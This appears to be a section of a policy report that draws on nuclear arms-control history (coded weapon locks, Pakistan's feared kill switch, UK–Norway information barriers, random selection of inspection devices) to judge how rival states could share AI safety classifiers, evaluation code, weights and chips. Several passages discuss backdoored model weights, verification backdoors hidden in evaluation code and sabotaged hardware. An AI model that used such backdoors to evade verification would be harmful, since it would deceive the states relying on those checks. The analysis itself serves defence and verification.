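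The receiver should also choose its own random seed, run the training on its own machines and use its own testers. It can add the supplier's test questions to its own, since they may reveal more failures and cannot hide any that the testers find with the receiver's questions.

Officials can safely start from the supplier's constitution, or list of rules, because they can read it in full, argue about it and rewrite it. They should look mainly for what is missing, because the generating model will write few examples about a danger that the rules don't cover.

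## Nuclear weapon locks and measuring equipment shared between states

In the 1960s, the United States explained the idea behind a new kind of lock for nuclear weapons but did not share the device. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would build its own version, as a state might now rebuild a rival's classifier from a published description. Forty years later, the United States considered giving such locks to Pakistan, which reportedly feared that they would contain a hidden off switch. Weapons scientists have also tried to build measuring equipment that two states could both rely on despite distrusting each other.

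### A lock that needs a code

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, and the soldiers who look after it receive the code only if a higher authority decides to use the weapon.

By the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on its allies' aircraft and missiles. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials wanted locks on the weapons to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records his decision to buy them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those for American forces.

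Some early locks had a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. A thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks have longer codes, shut down after too many wrong attempts, and sit deep inside the warhead, where they are harder to bypass.

### What the United States told the Soviet Union

A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a nuclear war, so the United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but the best-documented disclosure was only a public speech. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. There is no good public evidence that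 the United States handed over a lock or the engineering drawings for one.

Sharing the idea was enough because competent engineers could work out the rest. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers could have learned more from an actual lock, perhaps including how to get past the locks on American weapons. They would also have had little reason to install it, since they could not have been sure that it accepted only their own codes. A Soviet lock based on the American idea avoided both problems.

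The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed. In a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve their own safeguards against unauthorised use as they thought necessary, but neither had to accept the other's equipment.

RAND, an American research organisation, applies this precedent to AI in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). It argues that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer, but should avoid advancing Chinese AI capabilities. It suggests that cooperation on risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than technical help.

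The history of the locks supports this caution. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to the allies because he worried about their security. The plan for locks removed his objection, so a safety device helped more weapons reach Europe. A good safety classifier could similarly lead a rival to release a powerful model it would otherwise have held back.

### The locks Pakistan did not get

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret program to help protect the weapons. The money paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors.

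Officals also debated whether to share PALs, but concluded that the law did not allow it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States from helping any country make nuclear weapons except the five recognised nuclear powers, which do not include Pakistan. The newspaper added that the Pakistanis suspected any American technology in their warheads might include a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons.

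The locks never arrived, so the suspicion remains untested, but it was reasonable. A lock is built to disable a weapon, whereas antivirus software has to be altered before it can damage a computer. A dishonest supplier would only have to keep some control over the lock's mechanism, such as a secret code that locked the weapon permanently. Pakistani engineers could have tested their own codes thousands of times without finding the secret one, and might have discovered the problem only in a war. Sabotaged locks could also have disabled the whole arsenal, which a hidden fault in a pair of night-vision goggles could not.

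Pakistani officials have since said that their warheads have code locks developed in Pakistan. Outsiders cannot judge how good the locks are, but Pakistan does not have to wonder whether the United States holds a second set of codes.

A supplier can also give advice on the receiver's own design. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that American scientists had secretly helped France's nuclear program through "negative guidance". The French described what they were planning, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. France still had to trust the Americans not to mislead it, but its own scientists understood the design and could check the advice.

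### A device that might lie or spy

States that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads need a way to prove that they have done so. A state (the host) might show foreign inspectors a sealed container and declare that it holds a warhead. The inspectors cannot look inside, because the design is secret. A radiation detector could show whether the container held plutonium, but detailed readings could also reveal how the warhead was made.

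The inspectors fear that a device supplied by the host will give false results, for example by reporting a warhead when the container holds a fake, while the host fears that the inspectors will spy through a device they supply. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that each side will normally want to be the last to examine the device before its use, but only one can be.

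An information barrier deals with the host's fear by using electronics and procedures to keep the detailed readings inside the device, compare them with an agreed standard, and show only whether the object passes. This makes the inspectors' problem worse, because they see only a pass or fail signal, which is easy to fake.

### The British and Norwegian design

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes of a joint design, one built in each country. Each had a radiation detector and an electronic unit, which showed a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red light if not. The unit then deleted its data.

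The designers used standard electronic parts and divided the unit into modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take apart the one removed to look for changes. After the measurement, they could still in principle check every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009, in an exercise where an imaginary nuclear state dismantled a bomb. To avoid spreading nuclear secrets, Norway played the nuclear state and the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked. However, the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area and the inspectors did not authenticate it, so the exercise left out one of the hardest parts of the problem.

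In December 2010 Britain played the host in an exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, with instructions to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors could not bring their own seals for the containers, but they could choose at random from the host's. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012) reports that random selection partly made up for having to use the host's equipment. The inspectors still finished with little confidence in the results. The host had not told them how the containers were built, so they could not judge whether the seals would work. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked radiation measurement.

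The project moved on to real plutonium in 2012, with tests at Dounreay in Scotland. The new version checked whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, explains that the team wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler, which could hide a trick like Thompson's. Assembly code corresponds closely to the machine's own instructions but is tedious to read. The two governments stressed that the device was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

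They also distinguished trust, which is a belief about another state's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. A state can have very little trust in a rival and still be confident that it would catch the rival cheating.

Britain and Norway are allies, so their success does not show that enemies could work together. But the United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

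### A processor from the 1970s

Modern electronics make authentication harder because a processor with billions of transistors has plenty of room for a hidden function. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

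Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such a chip. It is so slow and limited that hiding a function in it would be extremely difficult. Its designers also had no idea that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have prepared a way to cheat. A state choosing between suppliers can apply the second reason to other technology, since a product made before the dispute arose is less likely to contain sabotage aimed at that state.

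The device compares an object's radiation with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where *Mᵢ* is the number of rays measured in a band and *Tᵢ* is the number in the template. If the template has 400 rays in one band, a measurement of 420 adds 1 to the total and a measurement of 500 adds 25. The object passes if the total over all 12 bands is below an agreed limit.

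A measurement takes two or three minutes, and the program is about 4,000 bytes long, or roughly two pages of text. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then repeated the measurements with a weak caesium source added. With the limit set at 100, the device clearly separated the two sets of results.

Kütt and Glaser did not test their device on a warhead, and using an old processor does not make the whole device trustworthy. Another chip turns the detector's signals into numbers, and if someone had tampered with that chip, the processor would analyse false data. Manufacturers also still make the processor, the 6502, so a saboteur could supply a new, altered chip that looked like an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chips with X-rays or confirming their age. They wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that both a host and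 an inspector would accept.

### Choosing one unit and dismantling the rest

Even if the inspectors can recognise tampering, the host will not let them take a device apart after it has measured a secret warhead. Random selection lets them examine identical copies instead. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose six steps:

1. Both sides design the device together and reject any "black box", meaning a part that one of them does not fully understand.
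2. The host checks several finished copies to make sure that they cannot leak secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal any that remain as spares.
4. The inspectors take their copy apart at home, with as much time and equipment as they need.
5. Both sides test the chosen device at the host's site.
6. They use it on the warhead.

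Either side can veto the design. Under most treaties, the host also gets to inspect the other side on a later visit, which discourages it from making unreasonable demands.

Suppose the host supplies ten units, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and dismantle the other nine. If the host has doctored only one unit, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors will use it for the measurement, find nothing wrong with the other nine, and miss the sabotage. If the host has doctored all ten, the inspectors are certain to use a doctored unit, but they also have nine doctored units to examine.

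The table gives the host's chance of using a doctored unit without getting caught. The middle column assumes the inspectors have an independent 50% chance of recognising the tampering in each doctored unit they dismantle.

| Doctored units out of ten | Inspectors always recognise tampering | Inspectors recognise it half the time | Inspectors never recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
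| 2 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |

The middle column is probably too optimistic. If all the doctored units contain the same alteration, inspectors who miss it in one are likely to miss it in the rest, so the last column applies. Dismantling fewer units also weakens the method. If perfect inspectors took apart only one of the nine, a host that had doctored five units would have a 28% chance of success.

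MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection does not solve every problem. The device and its copies must stay identical after the draw, but the device sits in the host's building, where the host could alter it. Seals and constant supervision help. Building the equipment from small modules, such as a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, also helps because the inspectors can take home a few modules instead of a whole machine. However, modules that are too small are hard to track.

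### What would work for AI

Joint design could work for evaluation code. Two rivals could agree on what a test should measure and how to score it, then each write their own program, much as Britain and Norway each built a prototype. If they ran both programs on the same recorded answers, any difference in the scores would reveal a mistake or tampering in one of the programs. But a flaw hidden in the agreed design would end up in both programs, so a verification backdoor could survive the comparison. The rivals would also need the rule against black boxes. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude a language model as the grader, because neither side could fully explain how the model reached its scores.

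Simplicity is also worth copying where possible. A program that only sends questions, records answers and marks them can be short enough to read in full, although nobody can reduce a large model to a few thousand parts. The Inspect framework, with its 41 direct dependencies, is much more convenient but much harder to check. Rivals could use a minimal program for the few tests whose results matter most to both, and whatever they liked for the rest.

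The party that distrusts the equipment should make as many of the choices as possible. In arms control, for example, the Open Skies Treaty lets a country inspect a foreign observation aircraft before it flies over, or supply its own aircraft for the foreign observers to use, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A state that receives a rival's AI model can similarly insist on using its own computers and test questions.

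Random selection does not help with software or weights. Inspectors need it for physical devices because ten of them can differ in ways that are hard to see, but comparing hashes immediately shows whether ten copies of a file are identical. If they are, examining nine reveals no more than examining one. A ministry that fears its copy was doctored specially for it can compare the hash with that of a copy downloaded elsewhere. It still has to work out what the weights do, and if its experts cannot recognise the backdoor, its situation matches the last column of the table, where all ten units are doctored.

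The method could work better for AI chips, which are physical objects. A state that buys thousands of them from a rival could pick some at random and take them apart, and a supplier that had altered only a few might be caught. But the inspectors would have to recognise a malicious change among billions of transistors. The 6502 has only 4,237, and it became trustworthy largely because people could map them all.
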